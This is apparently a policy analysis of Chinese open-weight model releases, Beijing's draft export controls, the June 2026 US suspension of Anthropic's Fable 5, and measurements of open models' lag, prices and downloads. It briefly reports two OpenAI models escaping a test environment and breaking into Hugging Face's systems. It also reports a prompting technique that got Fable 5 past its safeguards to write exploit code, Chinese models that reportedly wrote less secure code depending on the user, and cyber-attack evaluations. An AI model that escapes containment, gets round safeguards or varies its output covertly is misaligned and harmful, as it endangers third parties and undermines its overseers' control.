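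When an open release pushes down American companies' prices, every Chinese developer benefits, but only the one that published the model gives up exclusive sales. If a release costs Anthropic 100 million dollars in sales and ten Chinese companies share the benefit equally, the publisher gains at most 10 million. The motive to weaken American companies this way is therefore stronger for a government, which cares about the whole industry, than for any one company. A company would probably need state support or another benefit, such as fame, to make publishing worthwhile.

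### Disagreement inside the companies

Moonshot's employees disagree about whether to release open weights, which they would have little reason to do if the company were carrying out a state order. Its technicians told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured open weights because of what they let the team build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while managers cared more about income from hosted access. Jamestown says the split may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the cloud division's chief technology officer. Alibaba had published the weights of most Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service, and it later kept Qwen-3.7 closed as well.

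On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba said that Qwen-3.8 would be open. The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason. It may have been, but Moonshot had announced K3 that week and drawn a lot of attention, which would give a competitor a commercial reason to announce an open model too. The speech and the K3 announcement came within a day of each other, so we can't tell from the date of Alibaba's promise which one prompted it.

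Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin at the conference that the government was not pressing them to close their weights, and that Alibaba had kept models closed for business reasons. They depend on the government's goodwill, so they might say this whether or not it was true. But Alibaba kept two of its best models closed while officials were enthusiastic about openness, and nobody has reported a penalty.

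DeepSeek may be different. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of it, that it has no conventional business model, and that its value rests partly on an expectation of state support. It also intends to keep publishing. If the other companies' releases became unprofitable and stopped while DeepSeek's continued, a state purpose would explain DeepSeek's releases better than a commercial one.

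### What each explanation predicts

Kotasthane and colleagues consider five explanations for Chinese releases: low training costs, national prestige, damage to American companies' revenue, state-backed capital that can absorb losses, and demand for Chinese cloud services and infrastructure. Low training costs and state-backed capital explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but not why it prefers to. The company has already spent the training money, however much it was, by the time it decides, so the choice depends on whether it would gain more from publishing the model than from selling access.

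The remaining explanations make different predictions about who publishes and when they stop.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The state directs releases | Companies publish even at a loss, and officials prevent them from closing models | ByteDance and Alibaba have kept strong models closed without any reported penalty |
| Chips are scarce | Companies with few chips publish, and stop when they get more | Moonshot and ByteDance fit, Alibaba does not |
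| Foreign customers distrust hosted Chinese models | Companies that want foreign business publish | Z.ai gives this as its own reason |
| Free models hurt the leaders | Companies that are behind publish, and stop if they take the lead | Moonshot fits, but no Chinese company has yet taken a clear lead |
| Free models sell cloud services | Companies with large clouds publish most | Alibaba mostly fits, but Moonshot publishes without a large cloud |
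| The state tolerates a business choice | Companies choose differently and change their minds, and officials act only at the limits | The mixture of open and closed models fits |

Most of these reasons can be true at once, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect the policy to last because it has more reasons behind it than it needs. That is reasonable if the reasons are independent, but several of them depend on Chinese companies being behind. A company with the best model in the world could sell it to customers who now hesitate, would need publicity less, and would have its own prices as market leader to protect. If a Chinese company took the lead, three or four of the reasons could therefore disappear together.

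The most informative cases are those where a company and the government want different things. If a company tried to withhold the weights of a profitable model and officials made it publish them, that would be strong evidence of state direction. If a company wanted to publish and officials refused, that would show that the state controls releases, but not that it planned the earlier ones. Alibaba's closed models come closest to the first case, but officials do not appear to have forced the company to release them.

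Subsidies are another possible test of intent. Chinese provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of the cloud computing used to train models, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. The vouchers would be payment for openness if only companies that publish their model weights could get them, but they are general support for the AI industry if closed developers get them on the same terms.

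On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese companies release open weights for business reasons, and that the state tolerates and increasingly values these releases. Beijing did not need to start the practice to use it in its diplomacy, and official approval may make companies slightly more willing to publish.

### The move toward tiers

By 2026 some government advisers wanted open releases to be judged case by case. At a roundtable held that May by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing, a law scholar at Nankai University, proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

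Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Applied literally, the rule on computer flaws would cover most strong general models, since they can all find software flaws to some extent.

Quartz (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, based on three people with knowledge of the talks, that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered open and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. There was no timetable, and it was not certain that any rule would follow. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release.

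FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank, adds that officials discussed simple licences for weaker models, closer control of stronger ones, and harsher penalties for distillation (training one model on another's answers). They also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. On 21 July, the Financial Times reported that regulators were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

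Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* pointed out that there was still no published rule, only the reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from the scholars' roundtable. The proposal resembled what the meetings had reportedly discussed, but the two are separate, because a professor at a court's roundtable does not speak for the commerce ministry. By late July, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. In October the ministries published a draft catalogue that would grant automatic licences to most open releases and ban a few technologies.

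The motive for these controls is as uncertain as the motive for the releases. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington control access to Anthropic's Mythos and wanted the same ability. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, writing for DigiChina, could not tell whether officials were more worried about dangerous AI or about losing valuable know-how. Officials worried mainly about danger would stop a dangerous model from circulating inside China as well, while those worried mainly about know-how would let Chinese users have it and deny it only to foreigners.

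The talks were also hard to reconcile with what company leaders told Graylin at the conference ten days after the Reuters report. Graylin offered three explanations: the leaders did not know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general order to close weights. The October draft best fits the third explanation. Z.ai, which took part in the talks, published GLM-5.3 that same month.

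A machine-learning engineer at Z.ai told Jamestown that officials might not be alarmed yet because few actors have enough chips to use the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States does, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models. Commey's analysis of substitutes leads to the same conclusion about states. This argument will fail if a Chinese model becomes the strongest in the world, because the United States would then have no substitute. It also does little to rule out a threat from small groups, who can rent a few machines.

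### What it means to keep the option of withholding

With the October draft, the Chinese government has begun to set up a formal way to refuse future releases. This makes it hard to describe China as committed, in Schelling's sense, to open release, no matter how many models its companies have published.

A government that valued releases highly might still refuse to promise them, so keeping the option open does not show that Beijing sees no strategic value in them. Suppose a binding promise to publish every model would gain the state *R* per generation of models, beyond what it gets by deciding case by case. Suppose also that there is a chance *q* that the state would regret publishing the next model, with a loss of *L*. The promise is worth making only if *R* is greater than *qL*. If *q* is one in ten and *L* is 30, *R* must be more than 3.

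*R* is probably small, because foreign developers already adopt Chinese models without such a promise. *qL* probably grows as models get better at attacking computer systems. A government in this position would likely pair openness with control, as Xi does, whether its interest in open models was strategic or merely economic, so his speech does little to show which it is.

Keeping the option may even be worth more than using up the leverage it provides. In the second section's game, the releasing state got a payoff of 5 from a believable threat to publish and 4 from publishing, but it could make that threat only about a model it still held. A power to withhold also lets Beijing reward its friends. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Beijing might one day give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization technical help or computing power that others would not get, or delay the public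 release of new weights by six months while Chinese companies sell access to them.

How much leverage this would provide depends on what Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay, the time developers in other countries would need to replace the missing Chinese models. If the delay were 12 to 18 months, countries that had built on Chinese models would have reason to bargain. If it were only a few months, those countries could wait, and Chinese companies would have lost users without gaining leverage.

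Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028, once a few large companies dominate the Chinese industry, foreign users find it expensive to leave Chinese systems, and developers elsewhere publish enough to keep prices low without China's help. They wrote this in August 2026, and the ministries published their draft ten weeks later. The forecast may still be right about when Beijing starts refusing releases, but the government drafted the power to refuse them before any of the three conditions was fully met. A foreign ministry or company that relies on free successors to K3 should plan for the possibility that one will not be released.

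## How the United States and third countries responded

If publishing a model changes a rival government's best response, that government should act differently after a strong release, partly because of it. The US government changed its treatment of AI models several times in 2026. The most abrupt change came in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against an American company and dropped them eighteen days later. Several foreign developers launched products during that period, and some analysts interpreted the launches as responses to the US action.

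### June 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

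| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 14 June | Rio de Janeiro's city government publishes an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen |
| 16 June | Z.ai posts the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 18 June | House members from both parties ask for the order's legal justification |
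| 22 June | The Tokyo company Sakana AI launches Fugu |
| 23 June | The Beijing company 360 Security unveils Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The diffusion rule would have been the first, but it never took effect. The vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026) included the House letter in its suspension log.

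### What the timing can show

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the launches by Z.ai, Rio and Sakana as deliberate responses to the order. They date the open release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the day after the order. But Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that only paying subscribers got the model that day and that the weights came out on 16 June.

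No company trains a model in a day, so Z.ai must have started work on GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, long before the order. Rio's city government had posted an open model built on Qwen as early as 26 January, according to PromptLayer's *Rio-3.0-Open*. Sakana had been testing Fugu with outside users since 25 April, Noqta reports. Its spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026).

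Coincidence is also more likely than it looks, because developers release models often. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. If ten developers each launched something every sixty days, on dates unrelated to Washington's actions or to one another, the chance of at least one launch would be about 15 per cent on a given day and 84 per cent within ten days. An analyst looking back over the ten days after a US action would therefore usually find a launch that could be mistaken for a response.

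The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the morning of 13 June, Beijing time, so Z.ai's staff had a full working day, enough time to bring a launch forward and rewrite the advertisement. They presented GLM-5.2 with the words "no regional limits, technical access without borders", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. They posted the weights three days after first offering the model, while Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days by RedMonk's count. This is consistent with a hurried release, though a single short gap is weak evidence.

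Sakana AI used the order in its marketing, citing the controls on Fable and Mythos in *Sakana Fugu* and promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But Fugu is a hosted service, and Sakana did not publish its weights. A small model with 7 billion parameters divides each task and passes the parts to other companies' models. If one supplier withdraws, Fugu can switch to another, but an order covering every American supplier would remove all the American models from its pool.

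Even if these developers timed every launch to exploit the order, they were responding to an American control. The strategic claim requires the reverse, that a foreign release changes what Washington does.

### Why Washington dropped the order

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The government issued the order after learning of their report. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

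Anthropic replied that substitutes were already available. It gave the same task to other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including seven American models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The US government could have restricted the American models too, but it could not switch off a Chinese one. Kimi K2.7 therefore strengthened the argument against the order, but only slightly, because the government was already letting foreigners use the seven American models. Anthropic's account does not mention GLM-5.2.

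The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, the German broadcaster DW reports.

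Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Officials had begun to check the strongest American models before release, when a delay doesn't take away anything users already rely on, but they have no similar influence over Z.ai or Moonshot.

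### From the AI Action Plan to the industry letter

The Trump administration wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It wanted to encourage American releases but left each developer to decide whether to release its models. In 2024, NTIA had suggested that open weights could strengthen cooperation with allies and build ties with developing countries.

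Kimi K3 tested this policy a year later, when senior officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced K3, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

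The letter does not mention China, although its request would cover Chinese as well as American models. Many signatories would lose money from a ban, because cloud companies rent out Chinese models, start-ups build products on them, and NVIDIA sells chips to the people who run them. This common interest helps explain why so many competitors agreed on a text.

The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American laboratories accuse Chinese developers of using it to copy their models and want legal protection for cooperating against it. The signatories called distillation a normal technique and asked lawmakers to address unlawful copying with narrower rules. By November, The Business Times was reporting an American crackdown on distillation.

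A developer that copies a hosted model this way must send it a great many questions, so the American company can try to spot the accounts and close them. If the copier then publishes its own model, anyone can use what it learned. Open release therefore gives Washington a stronger reason to police access to American hosted models, since that is its last chance to prevent the copying.

### How a ban on a downloadable file would work

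The US government can't stop Moonshot from posting model weights in Beijing. It could forbid people in the United States to supply or use them, and the ban's effect would depend on whom it covered.

Federal agencies and their contractors would be the easiest to reach, because the government writes their contracts. Companies that host models would be almost as easy, because there are few large ones and they have addresses and customers in the United States. Willison found nine providers offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter the day after its weights appeared, and NVIDIA has offered it through a trial service since 2 July. Most people who use a very large model rent it from a host, so an order to hosts could remove a model from most American products within days. The government could also tell Hugging Face to take the files down, but copies would remain on BitTorrent and on Chinese sites.

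A company that had already downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines would be much harder to catch. Its use of the model creates no traffic that an outsider can recognise, so inspectors would depend on audits or informants. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky in 2024, it forbade sales and updates but did not penalise people who kept the program. That was enough because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar ban would not disable a downloaded model, which keeps working as before without them.

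The government would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. NVIDIA compressed GLM-5.2 to make it run faster and published the result. Rio's officials trained Qwen further and put the city's name on it. A rule could cover every descendant of a Chinese model, and investigators could often prove descent by comparing the weights, since further training changes most of them only slightly. But an American company could train a fresh model on a Chinese model's answers, and the two would share no weights. A country-of-origin label would face the same difficulty. It would have to rely on what developers declared, and an accurate label for many models would list two or three countries.

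A ban on Chinese models could also hurt American cyber defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. It then used NVIDIA's compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). A ban would have prevented this unless it made an exception for such work.

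There are still reasons to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that tests found them far easier to hijack than American models, and that several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Barring agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure from using them would address much of that risk and would be enforceable. A general ban would mainly extend the restriction to private users, whose use officials can seldom detect, and would not affect use abroad. Brookings compares a general ban to the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which left Americans with fewer and more expensive cars while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere.

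In November the idea of banning open-weight models was still at an early stage. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Whether American companies should publish more

Advocates of more American releases point out that Chinese laboratories have become the usual source of open weights. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to American companies releasing open models irregularly, so developers who build on one can't plan on a successor. It proposes that Congress grant the antitrust protection American laboratories want, on the condition that any laboratory claiming it publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

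This would create a penalty for abandoning a release policy, which normally carries none. A laboratory that stopped publishing would presumably lose its protection, and in Caruana and Einav's model such a penalty makes a commitment hold. Users of Chinese models can rely only on the developers' past conduct.

Brookings expects people everywhere to adopt the best model they can get, from any country, so good American weights would spread as widely as Chinese ones. It adds that outsiders can examine an open model for faults, and that a drone or a car can run one on board without waiting for a distant data centre. It is also concerned that a few closed companies could gain enough power to shape the rules for everyone else.

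In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Jamison argues that foreign customers whom Washington turns away will find other suppliers and stay with them. This argument supports selling American AI abroad in any form. Jamison would make exceptions for capabilities with clear military uses and for hostile governments, which a company can apply only to a hosted model. However, the June order gave foreign customers a good reason to distrust hosted American models, and publishing the weights would remove that reason.

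The June episode is also good evidence for restriction. Anthropic learned of a hole in Fable's safeguards and closed it within three weeks for every user at once. It could do so because the classifiers run on its own servers and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. If it had published the weights, anyone could have run the model without the classifiers.

Publishing weights would also give a rival the results of expensive research. CNAS notes that closed companies spend heavily to protect their weights from theft. A state short of chips gains a lot when someone else has already done the training.

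Both positions depend on which model a company wants to publish. By Commey's reasoning about substitutes, a model no stronger than K3.1 Pro would give hostile states almost nothing, but one like Mythos 5 would give them a lot. Manhattan Institute's risk evaluations take this difference into account, and so does *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes several degrees of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety.

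A case-by-case test can still allow a large increase in capability through a series of small ones. If evaluators approve any model that is at most 5 per cent more capable than the best public one, ten releases that each add the full 5 per cent would raise the public level by 63 per cent. Evaluators would therefore need an absolute limit for the most dangerous abilities as well as a comparison with what is already available. Foreign developers could still exceed that limit, and American companies would then have to decide whether to follow.

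### What third countries chose

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both built on Qwen, as evidence that unreliable access to American models pushes governments toward Chinese weights. The June order cannot explain Singapore's choice, which came earlier. AI Singapore, the national research programme, adopted Qwen in November 2025 for its model of Southeast Asian languages, after building earlier versions on American open models. It needed a strong base to retrain for languages that large companies neglect, and using an open model meant it didn't have to pay for the original training.

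Other governments built on European open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an index of national model projects, counts six that use models from the French company Mistral, including projects in Denmark and Bulgaria. The most recent, in Poland, was announced in February 2025. The index also warns that if Meta keeps its best models closed, many national projects will have to find another base model.

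These governments all want AI sovereignty, or control over how people build and use AI within their borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes this as a once niche concern that many countries now share. The United States has a programme to export American AI. However, Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), which summarises a CNAS article, says many governments would rather define sovereignty for themselves than accept an American definition.

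America's allies mostly hedged in response to the June order. Sakana's co-founder Ren Ito urged Washington to protect its closest allies' access and said that American models "remain important to Asia". The Next Web reports that India was debating a $5 billion fund for its own AI, which, like Ito's appeal, does not amount to a switch to Chinese models.

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. It waives both duties for developers who publish the weights under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

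That line could separate two of the best-known Chinese models. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. By that estimate, K3 would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used roughly that many for the much smaller K2, so K3 is probably over. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active weights and would cross the line only after about 42 trillion tokens. Its MIT licence also has almost no conditions, unlike K3's licence. GLM-5.2 may therefore qualify for the exemption, while K3 almost certainly does not. An American model with the same licence and training compute would get the same treatment.

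The European think tank Centre for Future Generations points out that building on Chinese weights replaces one dependency with another. But while Washington could switch off a hosted model overnight, Beijing could only stop the next version of Qwen from coming out. That possibility became more pressing after China's draft controls in October. Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that ending Chinese releases might hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

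A government can reduce what it would lose if a supplier stopped publishing models by investing in data and tests that work with any model. Most of what Singapore added to Qwen came from its own collection of texts in regional languages, and it could use those texts and its tests to retrain a different base model. AI Singapore has already changed base models once.

### Whether Washington relaxed, kept or moved its controls

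By July 2026 Washington had relaxed some of its chip controls, approving limited exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the chip because it wanted them to use Chinese ones. This counts against the idea that China publishes models to get American chips. In the worked game, the releasing state gained 3 points when the rival relaxed its controls. If Beijing would rather not have the chips, the gain is smaller and could be too small to justify the release. In November Washington tightened its controls again with the rule on remote access to chips.

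Washington moved its controls on the strongest American models to the period before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review. Chinese releases do not explain this shift very well, because GLM-5.2 and K3 came out after the order and officials were worried about what American models could do. Beijing's talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models also followed concern about Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In both capitals, the new controls seem to have been a reaction to a powerful closed model.

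The United States did not restrict published weights, and its exclusion for published technology was still in force in December. Officials responded to K3 by suggesting a ban on Chinese models. The worked game does not cover such a ban, which would be a new domestic restriction, because it allowed the rival only to keep or relax its export controls. The game also left out the option that Brookings and the Manhattan Institute recommend, which is for American companies to publish strong models of their own.

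## Measurements of whether released models set the baseline

A free model can set a baseline in three senses. It may give everyone abilities close to those of the best closed models, limit what closed developers can charge, or lead people to build so much on one country's technology that switching becomes expensive. One can happen without the others. For example, a model could nearly match its closed competitors without lowering their prices or making it expensive for its users to switch.

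### How far the best open models trail

Evaluators usually state the capability gap as the time between an open model and the first closed model that scored at least as high. A small difference in score can change this lag by months. Suppose closed models scored 80 in January and 100 in June. An open model that scores 80 in August is seven months behind, but one that scores 81 is two months behind.

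Raschka (2026) calculated lags this way in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI has its own general index, and Barry used an Epoch index of cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) covered five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered only cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

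| Open model | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3, at release | General index | 3 | Raschka |
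| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | General index | 2 | Raschka |

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by six months because they use different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included unpublished questions. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train for well-known tests, deliberately or not, and a test on which every strong model gets nearly full marks cannot show which is stronger. Under the diffusion rule, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, officials would have had to choose among such tests.

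AISI gives a range because it ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

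Kimi K3 raised the level of open-weight models again in July, but not to that of the closed frontier. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most serious result an attacker can get from a browser flaw is to run code of their choosing on the target. K3 never did this on a set of 41 flaws, while the best models did it on an average of 20.

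By late September an open model could build complete attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous. But Barry's estimate of six to seven months is not far from theirs, and both are much shorter than the average wait of about a year for adversaries in Commey's main example.

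General indexes put the best open models closer to the frontier than cyber tests do, and the lag is not clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a company blog post from June, extended a trend line on one benchmark until the gap reached zero on that date, but warned against trusting a single benchmark. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Raschka put it 93 days behind.

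K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot posted its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by 29 days because no better open model was released. If none followed, the lag would reach a year at the start of September 2027, even if the files remained permanently available.

When closed models improve quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. These lags also start from a closed model's public release, and a laboratory may have had the same abilities in private for some time before that.

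Two models with equal scores may not be equally useful. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed models tend to handle new and varied requests better than open models with similar scores. The best available score also depends on hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single chip 23 points below.

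### Whether free weights push prices down

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are much cheaper than the closed models closest to them in ability. Mozilla puts K3 two points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 30 per cent of Fable 5's list price. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader, at 60 per cent of its price.

AISI compared the cost of whole tasks that both models always solved, rather than list prices, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

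The cost advantage is smaller against a closed model that its developer designed to be cheap. CAISI looked for an American model with about the same ability and price per token as V4 Pro and found one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini about a month before V4 Pro came out, so it was not a response to V4 Pro, though it may have been a response to earlier open models.

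It is harder to show that open models make closed developers cut their prices, and there is little public evidence that a closed developer cut a list price because of a particular open release. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, but better chips and smaller models would have lowered that price even without open weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a smaller concession than a price cut. As competition grew in the summer of 2026, providers were giving subscribers "usage resets", which restore a used-up allowance.

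Closed developers can also avoid a price war by selling what open models do less well. On a test of professional office work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Customers apparently pay well for such advantages. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. By that estimate, closed models earn about twelve times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. This figure leaves out the money people save by running a free model themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in closed prices.

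Open models can also become more expensive. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla records as the first list-price rise for an open model. Even if V4 Pro's entire cost in AISI's test were multiplied by 4.6, it would be about $1.29 per task, still roughly a tenth of what Opus 4.5 cost.

A better test of the price claim would track closed products before and after a strong open release, comparing those the open model could replace with those it couldn't. Suppose K3 could replace a closed model for routine coding but not for long legal documents. If prices fell only for coding, K3 would be a likely cause. If prices for both fell equally, cheaper chips would be a better explanation. The test would still miss any effect on the launch price of a closed developer's next model, which might be lower than it would have been without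 the open release.

### What people download and build on

Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from its site over the past year, more than those of any other country. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites a study that puts China at 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models and the United States at 27.9 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models, and by March 2026 the Chinese ones had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion cumulative downloads, or 56 per cent. China leads in all three counts, but the size of its lead depends on which models and dates the researchers include.

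Hugging Face counts any request to its servers for a model's files as a download. A company's automatic test program that fetches a small model a hundred times a day adds 36,500 downloads a year without anyone asking the model a question, while a cloud company that fetches K3 once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. The count also excludes downloads from Chinese sites such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that other measures of use show the same trend toward Chinese models.

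Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Moonshot, Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Alibaba's lead is therefore mostly in models that run on ordinary machines, and is weak evidence of how much influence a very large model like K3 has.

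Lambert and Brand also adjust downloads for a model's size and age. By this measure, American companies do better with large models than they do in total downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the usual level for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well below the usual level.

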